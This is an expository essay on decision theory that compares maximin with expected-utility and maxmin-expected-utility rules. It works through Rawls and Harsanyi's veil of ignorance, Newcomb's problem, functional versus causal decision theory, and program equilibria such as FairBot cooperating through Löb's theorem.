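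Hubin objects that the first condition counts against maximising expected payoff but does not support maximin. Maximax also needs no probabilities, and ignorance alone does not make pessimism more reasonable than optimism. Harsanyi goes further and denies that anyone can avoid using probabilities. When someone chooses between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if he loses, she acts as though the result she bets on had a probability of at least one half. Similarly, he says, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain.

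Harsanyi is right about single choices, but his claim does not hold for a series of them. Someone who assigns a definite probability to state 1 would strictly prefer A in the first table above only if that probability were more than 0.9, and B in the second only if it were less than 0.9. No single probability can therefore explain the choices of a maximin chooser who has both preferences. Many people show a similar pattern in Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiments, preferring known odds to unknown ones whichever way they bet. Harsanyi would call the pattern irrational. He also argues that anyone who accepts a few compelling axioms must act on some set of probabilities, but that argument assumes an axiom much like column linearity, which a defender of maximin rejects.

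The second condition does more for Rawls. Hubin illustrates it with a payoff table of Rawls's. Each cell below gives an amount of goods, followed by Hubin's suggestion of what that amount might be worth to someone who cares little for anything above 5:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −7 (−7) | 8 (5.3) | 12 (5.7) |
| Option 2 | −8 (−8) | 7 (5.2) | 14 (5.9) |
| Option 3 | 5 (5) | 6 (5.1) | 8 (5.3) |

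Maximin picks option 3. Choosing it gives up at most 0.6 in value if things go well and avoids losing at least 12 if they go badly. Hubin calls such an option quasi-dominant, and agrees that choosing it is sensible unless the bad state has a negligible probability. But on these figures, someone who maximised expected value would make the same choice as long as the bad state, state 1, had at least a 5% chance. This supports Harsanyi's suspicion that maximin gives good advice only where it roughly agrees with expected value. It also means Rawls needs a rough judgement of probability, despite his first condition.

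Hubin doubts that people's values are like this. For the argument to work however large the possible gains, each gain above the minimum must be worth at least as much as all later gains combined. He points out that most Americans are well above any reasonable minimum, yet they don't think a $5,000 raise is only trivially better than a $500 one. Rawls could set the minimum so high that further gains would hardly matter, but then there may be no arrangement that can guarantee it.

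This difficulty matters because Rawls's argument assumes that some option guarantees a satisfactory minimum. If none does, maximin still picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. Suppose one option yields −100 or 50 and another yields −99 or 0. Maximin picks the second, giving up a possible 50 to make a catastrophe slightly milder. Rawls's second condition does not support that choice.

Even if some option secures the minimum, maximin is not the only rule that selects it. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested guaranteeing everyone the minimum and then maximising total utility. Hubin compares three options that pay 5, 6 and 8; 4, 22 and 36; and 5, 5 and 36. If 4 is enough, it is hard to see why anyone should turn down the second option. Rawls also accepts a refined version of his principle, which breaks a tie between the worst outcomes by comparing the next worst. Both the first and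 third options guarantee 5, but this version ranks the first higher, which gives up 28 in one state to gain 1 in another. Somebody who cared little about gains above the minimum would have no reason to insist on that ranking, so Hubin concludes that the second condition cannot be Rawls's main ground for maximin.

Rawls's third condition for using maximin is that other rules lead to intolerable institutions. Hubin thinks Rawls is appealing partly to the stability of a society that follows the difference principle and partly to our considered moral judgements. Harsanyi offers a case in which he thinks those judgements go against the principle. There is enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. The difference principle favours the cancer patient, who would gain a few months, over the patient who would be restored to full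 health. Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic structure of society and not for doctors allocating medicine. Harsanyi answered that a government dividing medical resources among hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same choice. He seems right about scale, though Rawls could still say that his principle governs basic institutions and that a health service is only one part of them. Hare's rule would also exclude intolerable positions whenever some arrangement avoids them, so the third condition is a reason for a guaranteed minimum, which is a weaker demand than maximin.

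### Equal chances behind the veil

Harsanyi keeps the veil of ignorance but replaces maximin with maximising expected utility. In a society of n people, the chooser assumes she has a probability of 1/n of being each of them, so she favours the society with the highest average utility. If one society gives three people utilities of 2, 8 and 8 and another gives them 3, 4 and 4, she chooses the first, whereas under maximin she would choose the second.

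Hubin notes that treating all possibilities as equally likely without restriction leads to contradictions. Suppose all we know about a cube is that its sides are between 0 and 2 centimetres long. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that the sides are under 1 centimetre is one in two. If all volumes are equally likely, it is only one in eight. Harsanyi's use of the idea is less exposed to this problem, because a society is already divided into people. He also offers a moral reason for the equal chances that does not depend on any principle about ignorance, which is that everyone's interests should count equally. His argument still assumes that we can compare different people's utilities. Harsanyi thinks we do so all the time, for example when we decide which friend most needs our help.

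De Coninck and Van De Putte (2024) show in *Original position arguments* that the veil of ignorance does not by itself decide between the two rules. They replace any choice between policies with one made by a person who knows neither the state of the world nor which member of society she is. They then ask which rules for society can be obtained by having her apply some rule for individual choice. These are exactly the rules for which it doesn't matter which person gets which payoff within a state, or in which state a given person gets each of their payoffs. Rawls's principle meets both conditions, with maximin as the individual rule, and so does Harsanyi's, with equal probabilities.

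Their result also gives a reason to doubt the whole method. A case like one of theirs has two people, A and B, and two possible states. The first policy gives 0 to A and 1 to B in both states. The second gives 1 to only A in one state and to only B in the other. The third gives 1 to both people in one state and 0 to both in the other. Many would think the first policy the least fair, since A gets 0 in both states. But any rule that passes the test must rank all three equally. De Coninck and Van De Putte suggest that a better model might separate ignorance about the world from ignorance about who one is.

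### From worst outcomes to worst-case expected value

The flight to Chicago embarrasses maximin because the traveller has to ignore what she knows about air safety. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, give the formal theory of maxmin expected utility, which lets her use that knowledge without settling on a single probability. She values an option f at

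J(f) = min over P in C of ∫ u(f) dP

where C is her set of probability models, u measures the utility of each outcome, and the integral is the option's expected utility under model P. Suppose her models put the chance of a crash between one in ten million and one in a million. Her lowest expected payoff from flying is about 9, compared with 5 for staying, so she flies.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if by this formula. Most of the axioms are standard requirements, such as that preferences be complete and transitive. The two distinctive ones concern mixtures. Suppose one bet pays 10 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, another pays the reverse, and the chance of state 1 is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Each bet has a worst-case expected value of 3. An even mixture of the two has an expected payoff of 5 in both states, so it is worth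 5 for certain. The axiom of uncertainty aversion states that if a person is indifferent between f and g, she likes a mixture of them at least as much:

if f ~ g, then δf + (1 − δ)g ≽ f, for any δ between 0 and 1

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) explains this as a preference for diversification.

Such a preference conflicts with the classical independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better. The chooser above is indifferent between the two bets, but if she mixes each half and half with the second bet, the first becomes worth 5 and the second stays at 3. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore weaken the axiom to certainty independence, which applies only when the third option pays the same in every state, because mixing with a fixed amount provides no hedge.

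*A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) describes its theory as a foundation for Wald's rule. The theory also reduces the problem with column linearity but doesn't remove it. If the chance of state 1 could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the chooser prefers B to A in both earlier tables. If it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.95, she prefers A in the first table and B in the second, as she would under maximin.

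The theorem derives the set of models from the chooser's preferences and doesn't establish which models a reasonable person should include, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to justify caution. The traveller can use accident records to exclude extreme models, but the parties behind Rawls's veil have no such records. If they exclude nothing, they are back to judging each option by its worst outcome. The theorem also shows only what follows if someone likes to hedge and is otherwise consistent, not that hedging is rational.

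### Can cautious choices look Bayesian?

A Bayesian maximises expected utility under a single prior probability distribution. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) considers all the procedures that minimise average risk under some prior. It proves that, under weak conditions, for any procedure outside this class there is one inside it whose risk is no higher in any state. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) applies this result to choice without known probabilities. Someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that do not fit expected utility, but she always chooses as though she were maximising it, even if she uses the minimax rule.

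The doctor in the earlier example illustrates this. Suppose she thought there was a 2/3 chance that the patient was ill. After a negative test the chance would be 1/3, and the expected loss would be 10/3 whether she treated the patient or not. After a positive test she would treat. Treating one in six patients who test negative is therefore among her best procedures, and nobody watching her could tell whether she was a minimax chooser or a Bayesian.

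The result depends on whether the chooser can randomise. If a safe option that pays 4 is added to the two bets that pay 10 in one state or the other, a cautious chooser restricted to these three options takes the safe one, because each bet's worst-case value is only 3. A Bayesian would not, because whatever probability she gave to state 1, one of the bets would be worth at least 5 to her. If the cautious chooser can toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, her expected payoff is 5 in either state, so she prefers the coin toss to the safe option. A Bayesian who thought the states equally likely would also be content with the coin toss. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (2022) relies on a general version of this argument, a lemma due to Pearce. It states that if there are finitely many states, any choice that is not best under any assignment of probabilities to them is worse in every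 state than some randomised choice.

A cautious person might still refuse the coin, because Aumann and Maschler's worry about mixed strategies also applies here. If it lands on the first bet, she is left with a worst-case value of 3 and may wish she had taken the 4.

Kuzmics's argument weakens the claim that maximin is irrational in any single problem, at least for a chooser who can randomise, but it doesn't show that she has stable beliefs. Suppose the loss from leaving an ill patient untreated rises from 10 to 20, with everything else unchanged. The minimax doctor now treats three in eight of the patients who test negative, and the prior that would justify her policy falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A Bayesian wouldn't lower her estimate of how likely the patient is to be ill just because missing the illness had become worse.

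A defender of maximin can answer that neither figure was the doctor's belief. She was balancing the harm she might do to ill patients against the harm she might do to healthy ones, and the prior is only a by-product of that. This is coherent, but the defender can then no longer claim that maximin tells her what to expect. She has to value the guarantee for its own sake, and accept worse outcomes in other states to get it, even when the worst state is very unlikely.

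## Applying maximin to acts or to policies

A guarantee covers only the outcomes that the agent thinks could follow from her choice. This is easy to overlook in the doctor's problem, where the patient may be ill or well whichever treatment the doctor chooses. When another player copies or predicts the agent, some combinations of their choices may be impossible, and the maximin choice can reverse depending on whether she counts them.

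Write Ω(a) for the set of outcomes that are possible if the agent chooses a. She makes the maximin choice by picking the option for which

min over o in Ω(a) of u(o)

is highest. The rule itself doesn't say what belongs in Ω(a). She has to get that from her decision theory.

### Playing against an exact copy

Suppose the other player in the earlier prisoner's dilemma is an exact copy who necessarily makes the same choice.

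| Outcomes counted as possible | Worst outcome of cooperating | Worst outcome of defecting | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| Only those where the choices match | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports that cooperating and defecting against such a replica both still have committed defenders. Someone who defects on causal grounds can be certain that the players will act alike and still ask what would happen if she defected while the replica's choice stayed the same. She counts a lone defection when she compares her options, even though she knows it won't occur.

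An FDT agent leaves lone defection off her list of possible outcomes because she treats both players' choices as the output of one procedure. Maximin cannot settle her disagreement with an agent who includes it, since both apply the rule correctly to their own lists.

The maximin choice is also very sensitive to how reliably the copy matches her choice. Suppose it matches 999 times in 1,000. Her expected payoff is 2.997 from cooperating and 1.004 from defecting, but the maximin choice is to defect, because all four outcomes are possible again. Worst-case expected value changes more gradually. If she knows only that the copy matches her with probability at least m, her lowest expected payoff is 3m from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates whenever m is above 1/3.

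Two copies can also share a randomised policy without getting the same result from their dice. If each cooperates with probability q, each expects

3q² + 5q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + 3q − q²

which is highest when q is 1, so they gain nothing by randomising. This depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 8 instead of 5, the expected payoff would be 1 + 6q − 4q², and two copies who each cooperated three times in four would expect 3.25. But this policy could leave either of them with 0, so an agent who looks only at worst outcomes would still cooperate for certain and take the 3.

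### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor takes the place of the copy. The agent can take a closed box alone (one-boxing) or take it together with a clear box containing 1 (two-boxing). The predictor has already put 10 in the closed box if it expected her to one-box, or left it empty if it expected her to two-box.

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 |
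| Two-box | 11 | 1 |

Two-boxing yields 1 more than one-boxing in either column, just as a prisoner always gets more by defecting. Lewis argued that Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma share a structure. A prisoner who cooperates in effect fills the other prisoner's closed box, and one who defects takes both of her own boxes.

Over all four outcomes, the worst result is 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the maximin choice is to two-box. If the predictor cannot be wrong, the only possible results are 10 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the maximin choice is to one-box. *Newcomb's Problem as an Epistemic Rorschach Test* suggests that people who disagree about how many boxes to take really disagree about whether the predictor's accuracy is a constraint or only a correlation. This explains well why the maximin choice changes. It is less convincing about causal decision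 theorists, many of whom would hold the contents of the box fixed and two-box even against a predictor that had never failed.

Now suppose the predictor is right with probability a, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing pays 10 when it is right and nothing when it is wrong. Two-boxing pays 1 when it is right and 11 when it is wrong. The expected payoffs are

one-boxing: 10a
two-boxing: 1 × a + 11(1 − a) = 11 − 10a

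One-boxing is better if 20a > 11, which means an accuracy above 0.55. With the traditional prizes of a million dollars and a thousand, an accuracy above 0.5005 would be enough. At an accuracy of 0.99, one-boxing is worth 9.9 and two-boxing 1.1. EDT and FDT agents accept this calculation. A CDT agent instead assigns a fixed probability f to the closed box being full, so one-boxing is worth 10f and two-boxing 10f + 1. She therefore two-boxes whatever f is, unless she suspects that she is a simulation the predictor is running.

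An agent who goes by worst-case expected value one-boxes if she knows only that the accuracy is between 0.5 and 1. One-boxing does worst at 0.5, where it is worth 5, and two-boxing does worst at 1, where it is worth 1. Two-boxing would be better at an accuracy of 0.5, by 6 to 5, but she cannot rule out an accurate predictor, against which two-boxing does badly. More generally, if the accuracy is between l and h, the worst-case values are 10l for one-boxing and 11 − 10h for two-boxing, so she one-boxes when the midpoint of the range is above 0.55. If she allows every accuracy from 0 to 1, these values are 0 and 1, and she two-boxes, as she would under plain maximin.

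### Tossing a coin against the predictor

The agent may be able to do better than 5 by randomising. Suppose she one-boxes with probability q. The predictor reads this policy but not the result of her draw. It makes a separate draw with the same probabilities to get its prediction, and a random error reverses the prediction with probability 1 − a. The closed box is then full with probability aq + (1 − a)(1 − q), and she collects the extra 1 whenever she two-boxes, so her expected payoff is

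10[aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)] + (1 − q)

If she tosses a fair coin, the bracket is 1/2 whatever the accuracy, and she expects 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. No other policy guarantees an expectation that high. If q is above 1/2, she expects 6 − q when the accuracy is 0.5, which is less than 5.5. If q is below 1/2, she expects 1 + 9q when the accuracy is 1, which is also less than 5.5. The coin works as a hedge, like the mixture of two bets in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, because one-boxers do badly when the predictor is inaccurate and two-boxers do badly when it is accurate.

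She would expect the same 5.5 even if the predictor could foresee the coin toss, provided it was equally accurate for both results. Half the time she would get the one-boxer's 10a and half the time the two-boxer's 11 − 10a, which average 5.5. Mixing was useless in the zero-sum game against an opponent who could foresee her draw, but the predictor, unlike that opponent, isn't trying to hurt her.

The guarantee depends on the predictor being equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. If it could be right only half the time about one-boxers and always right about two-boxers, the coin toss might be worth just 3, while one-boxing would still be worth 5. The coin toss also fails in Nozick's original version, because his predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomise, so the toss would be worth only the 0.5 from the clear box.

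Sometimes the best policy is a mixture even for an agent with no uncertainty about probabilities. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe twins named Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora must decide twice, with a drug to stop her from remembering the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

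F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea's expected payoff is 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p). She expects about 2.08 if she is certain to cooperate or certain to defect, but about 2.19 if she cooperates 88% of the time. She would miss this policy if she evaluated only the two acts. Randomising can also leave her expected payoff below her security floor of 2, which she can guarantee by defecting. If she cooperates 20% of the time, she expects only 1.77.

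### Opponents who may notice a change of plan

Another player may affect what an agent should do even if that player is neither a copy of the agent nor a reliable predictor. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, consider players who suspect that others might detect a change of plan. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a large penalty p. Each firm's board has to discuss the decision, which leaks with probability ε. If each firm believes that the other would respond to a leaked plan to sue by suing as well, a firm that switches to suing expects to gain r and lose εp. It is better off not suing if εp is greater than r, which can be true even when ε is small if p is large enough.

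The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma. A player who expects mutual cooperation gets 3 by cooperating. If she defects instead, she gets 1 if the other player notices and defects too, and 5 if he doesn't. Her expected payoff from defecting is 5 − 4ε, where ε is the probability that he notices, so she should cooperate if she thinks ε is greater than 1/2.

Halpern and Pass call a player rational if, for each alternative σ′ to her strategy σ,

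uᵢ(σ, μ) ≥ uᵢ(σ′, μ′)

where μ represents what she believes the others are doing and μ′ represents what she believes they would do if she switched to σ′. In ordinary game theory μ and μ′ are the same, because nobody reacts to a switch that nobody can see. Defecting then beats cooperating for any belief she might have. Once μ′ can differ from μ, this is no longer true.

To rule out a strategy whatever a translucent player believes, Halpern and Pass need a much stronger kind of dominance. A strategy σ is minimax dominated if some other strategy σ′ satisfies

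min over τ of uᵢ(σ′, τ) > max over τ of uᵢ(σ, τ)

where τ covers everything the others might do. In other words, the worst result of σ′ must be better than the best result of σ. Cooperation survives this test because its best result is 3 and the worst result of defecting is 1. One-boxing survives too, by 10 to 1. If a strategy passes, the player can always find beliefs that justify it, namely that the others are doing what suits her best and would do their worst if she switched.

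A maximin strategy is never minimax dominated, since no alternative has a better worst case. Among pure strategies, minimax dominance rules out exactly those whose best result is below what the player could have guaranteed. This test is much weaker than requiring a strategy to meet the security floor, because it excludes an option only when no belief about the other players could make that option meet the floor.

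The test can rule out more strategies when a player repeats it. Halpern and Pass describe a game in which two players each name a whole number from 1 to k. Both get the lower number, and whoever named the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 yields at most 1 and any other number yields at least 1.5, so neither player names 1. Once 1 is ruled out, naming 2 yields at most 2 and any higher number yields at least 2.5, and so on until only k is left. Each step assumes that a player believes the other would still be rational if she herself changed her strategy.

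A player whose choice survives the test can still end up with less than her security level. Suppose one option always gives her 100 and another gives her 150 or 50. The second survives, but she might choose it expecting 150 and get 50. Halpern and Pass show that this cannot happen if the players also know each other's strategies. Each then gets at least what she could guarantee in the game that remains after the deletions. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rules out one player cooperating while the other defects, which gives the cooperator 0, and leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection. An FDT agent facing a copy considers the same two outcomes, but here they follow from what the players know, not from any similarity between them.

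Translucency allows cooperation but does not require it. A player who believes that the other will defect whatever she does should still defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) similarly finds that, in a model of partial transparency, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium once transparency passes a threshold, but mutual defection always remains one. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) makes the stronger assumption that players predict each other perfectly, and uses it to extend the reasoning about copies to games where the players are in different positions.

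### Should we judge acts or policies?

Whether we judge acts or policies matters most when the agent sees something before she chooses, as in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If she sees 10 in the first box, two-boxing gives her 11 and one-boxing gives her 10. If she sees that it is empty, two-boxing gives her 1 and one-boxing gives her 0. She knows what each act would bring, so caution makes no difference, and any sensible rule for comparing acts favors two-boxing. But if she compares policies from the start, always one-boxing is worth nearly 10 against a very reliable predictor, and always two-boxing is worth little more than 1. An FDT agent compares policies, so she one-boxes even when she can see both prizes.

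Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls such recommendations insane, because the money is already there and the agent can't now change what the predictor expected. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares instead argue from results, since one-boxers leave with more money. The usual reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality, like someone who gives prizes to people for always choosing the alphabetically first option. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it is unfair to reward agents for how they decide, but they think it is fair to reward them for what they are going to do, because anyone can get the prize by predictably taking one box.

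Schwarz answers that which agent does better depends on what we measure. If we compare two agents who are both looking at a full box, the one who takes both boxes does better. FDT agents come out ahead only if we also count how often each kind of agent finds the box full. An engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime could reasonably count this, but which agent the engineer should build still depends on the environment. Schwarz also offers a case in which nobody rewards or punishes decision procedures. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. He ends up worse off than a CDT agent in his position, and the point about fairness doesn't obviously help.

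Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent who cares about other people. Suppose each prisoner values the sum of both payoffs. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6, mutual defection 2 and either mixed outcome 5. Cooperating is now the dominant option. It is also the maximin choice over all four outcomes, because its worst outcome is worth 5 and the worst outcome of defecting is worth 2. This easily reconciles cooperation with maximin, but it does so by changing the game. It also doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, where Schwarz's agent would still two-box.

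Another of Schwarz's objections affects maximin directly. An FDT agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave an answer that it mathematically can't give. Anything follows from a mathematically false supposition, including both that the box is full and that it is empty. The supposition would therefore not narrow the set Ω(a), and the agent would have no reason to exclude outcomes where she and her copy act differently. Schwarz suggests that she suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who makes a given choice, which could be true. Defenders of FDT need a supposition of this sort before they can say that maximin recommends cooperating with a copy.

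The philosopher William MacAskill gives a starker case against FDT. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box carries a small fee and the left-hand box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in the left-hand box if it expected her to choose the right-hand one on seeing the bomb. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She looks into the left-hand box and sees a bomb. Under FDT, she should take that box and die, because an agent with that policy almost never sees a bomb and avoids the fee.

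A maximin agent takes the right-hand box here, even if she applies the rule to whole policies, because the worst result of going left is death and the worst result of going right is the small cost. If she goes by worst-case expected value, her choice depends on how far she trusts the stated error rate. If the small cost is a loss of 1 and death is a loss of a million, she goes left only if she can rule out error rates above about one in a million. MacAskill's case is therefore an objection to maximising expected value over policies, and an agent could judge policies and still avoid the explosion that FDT accepts. She would then incur the small cost almost every time, which is much like refusing to fly to Chicago.

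A recent proposal for ending the dispute is to read FDT and similar theories as theories of commitment rather than choice. On this reading, an agent should make one general commitment as early as possible, which is to always do what she would have wanted to be committed to doing. If she keeps it, she acts as an FDT agent would, but she need not claim that taking the bomb is a rational choice, only that it was rational to become someone who would take it.

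This makes FDT easier to understand, and it gives maximin a natural place, since an agent can choose the commitment with the best guarantee and accept that some later acts will fall short of it. It is less help to someone who sees the bomb and never made the commitment. It also leaves open which outcomes depend on the commitment. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor went by the agent's DNA at birth, a causal theorist choosing a policy at any later time would still choose to two-box, because no commitment of hers could change the prediction. Choosing policies instead of acts leads her to one-box only if she also accepts some connection between her policy and the prediction.

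### Agents who are similar but not identical

Real agents are seldom exact copies, and two agents who both accept FDT will usually carry it out in slightly different ways. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that this undermines cooperation between them. If each agent can only approximate the same ideal theory, using its own shortcuts, the two agents run different calculations. An FDT agent of the standard, causalist kind asks what would change if its own calculation came out differently. The other agent's calculation would not change, so defecting dominates and both agents defect.

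An agent using an evidential version of the theory treats its own answer as evidence about the other agent's. If the two approximations give the same answer with probability m, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth 5 − 4m, so the agent cooperates when m is above 5/7. The post concludes that the evidential version is preferable, at least in this respect.

A causalist might reply that the two agents could be running exactly the same calculation. The post answers that there are so many ways to approximate a theory that the chance of this is too small to matter. A better reply, which the post leaves unsettled, is that an agent trying to work out what the ideal theory recommends could reason as though it were choosing the ideal theory's answer, since both agents' approximations depend on that answer. Newcomb's problem is less of a worry because a prediction based on a model of this particular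 agent, including its shortcuts, depends on the agent's own calculation, though a prediction based only on general knowledge of people may not.

If the argument is right, causalist FDT and the maximin choice are closer in the prisoner's dilemma than they first appear. Both cooperate with an exact copy if only matching outcomes count as possible, and both defect against a near-copy. The maximin agent defects because the near-copy might not make the same choice, and the causalist defects because its choice doesn't affect whether the other agent cooperates. An agent who cooperates with near-copies has to treat its choice as evidence and accept some risk of getting 0. It can still respect worst-case expected value if a match is likely enough under every model it takes seriously.

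## Testing the guarantee between programs that read each other

Agents who are similar but not identical have to estimate how likely they are to act alike. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier gave an informal account of how such estimates can support cooperation. Gauthier's straightforward maximiser always takes the act with the highest expected payoff given what the others will do, so she defects in the prisoner's dilemma. His constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as she expects to get more this way than if everyone acted independently. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, acting independently brings her 1, which is also her security level, so she cooperates only when she expects to get more than that level.

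Gauthier thought it rational to become a constrained maximiser because people can partly tell what others are like, and will cooperate only with someone who seems likely to cooperate in return. But people misjudge each other, and a constrained maximiser who mistakes a defector for a cooperator gets 0. Programs that could read each other's code might avoid such mistakes by checking what the other will do instead of guessing.

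### Program games and their folk theorem

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to give away. A dollar spent fighting global warming is worth 2 units to both funds, while a dollar spent cleaning the streets of a fund's own town is worth 3 units to that fund alone. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean their streets, each gets 30,000. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a security level of 30,000.

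Now suppose each fund's managers submit a program to make the decision, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing. The managers are playing a program game, in which their options are programs. In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) calls a Nash equilibrium of such a game a program equilibrium. The simplest cooperative example uses a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. With the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two players who submit CliqueBot get 3 each. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1.

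Tennenholtz proved that the same method supports many other outcomes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate his result, which is a folk theorem like those for repeated games. Players can achieve a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium exactly when they could produce it by randomising independently and each player i gets at least

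min over s₋ᵢ of [ max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ]

where aᵢ is one of player i's options. This is her minimax payoff, the lowest level to which the others can hold her when she makes her best reply to their strategies. In a two-player game, the minimax theorem makes it equal to her security level. With more players it can be higher but never lower.

To support an outcome of this kind, each player submits a program that compares the other programs with an agreed text. If they all match, the program plays its agreed strategy. If one player's program differs, the others play whatever hurts that player most, so she gets no more than her minimax payoff and has no reason to deviate. In a two-player game, no equilibrium can give a player less than her minimax payoff, because she could always submit a program that ignores the other one and plays her maximin strategy, which would guarantee her security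 level.

Every program equilibrium therefore gives each player at least the floor, but the floor is low. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on programs that make Alice always cooperate and Bob cooperate half the time. Alice expects 1.5 and Bob expects 4. This is an equilibrium because Alice would get only 1 if she submitted any other program.

The argument also assumes that programs halt. Suppose Bob's program defects if it finds that Alice's program cooperates, and otherwise runs forever. If the rules allow Alice to submit only programs that let both programs halt, her best option is to cooperate and get 0. Cooper and colleagues exclude threats like this by requiring that the programs still halt if one player switches to another program that halts just as reliably. Penalising the player whose program runs forever would also remove the threat.

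None of this depends on FDT or EDT. Bob's program responds to the code Alice submits, so her choice of program causally affects what he plays. A CDT agent who expected Bob to submit CliqueBot would therefore submit it too. Submitting a program is also a binding commitment, and game theorists have long known that such commitments make cooperation easier. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that the approach relies on rational designers and leaves open how the program should learn or reason. Program games are thus better evidence about which guarantees a cooperative agent can have than about which decision theory is correct.

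### Why two FairBots cooperate

CliqueBot cooperates with very few programs. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* that two people invented CliqueBot independently in the 1980s. J. V. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and R. Preston McAfee wrote his as a formula of mathematical logic, so the two versions would have defected against each other.

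Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express claims about what a program will do.

When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on whether it can prove something about the other's. One might expect an endless regress that leaves both without a proof, so that both defect. In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for the statement that PA can prove φ. Löb's theorem says:

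if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ

In other words, PA can prove "if this statement has a proof in PA, then it is true" only for statements it can prove anyway. For example, if PA could prove this about "0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1. This limit is surprising, because anyone who trusts PA would accept the claim about every statement.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". If PA proves ψ, it also proves that ψ has a proof, because any proof in PA can be verified in PA. Together, these give a proof of φ. This reasoning can itself be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if ψ has a proof, then φ has one. The theorem assumes that PA also proves □φ → φ, so PA proves that if ψ has a proof, then φ. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ, and therefore φ.

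To apply the theorem, let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the first does, so PA proves □A → B. For the same reason, it proves □B → A.
2. If A and B both have proofs, then both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
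4. Putting these together, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. The argument doesn't depend on the two programs being identical, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages and many pairs that use different systems of axioms.

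The guarantee depends on FairBot defecting by default. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* also examines the opposite program, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, since the same reasoning now leads each to a proof that the other defects. The paper also analyzes CupodBot against a version of FairBot that searches proofs up to the same length. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

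### What FairBot and PrudentBot guarantee

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only after it proves that its opponent will cooperate, so it is unexploitable if its proof system is sound, meaning that everything the system proves is true.

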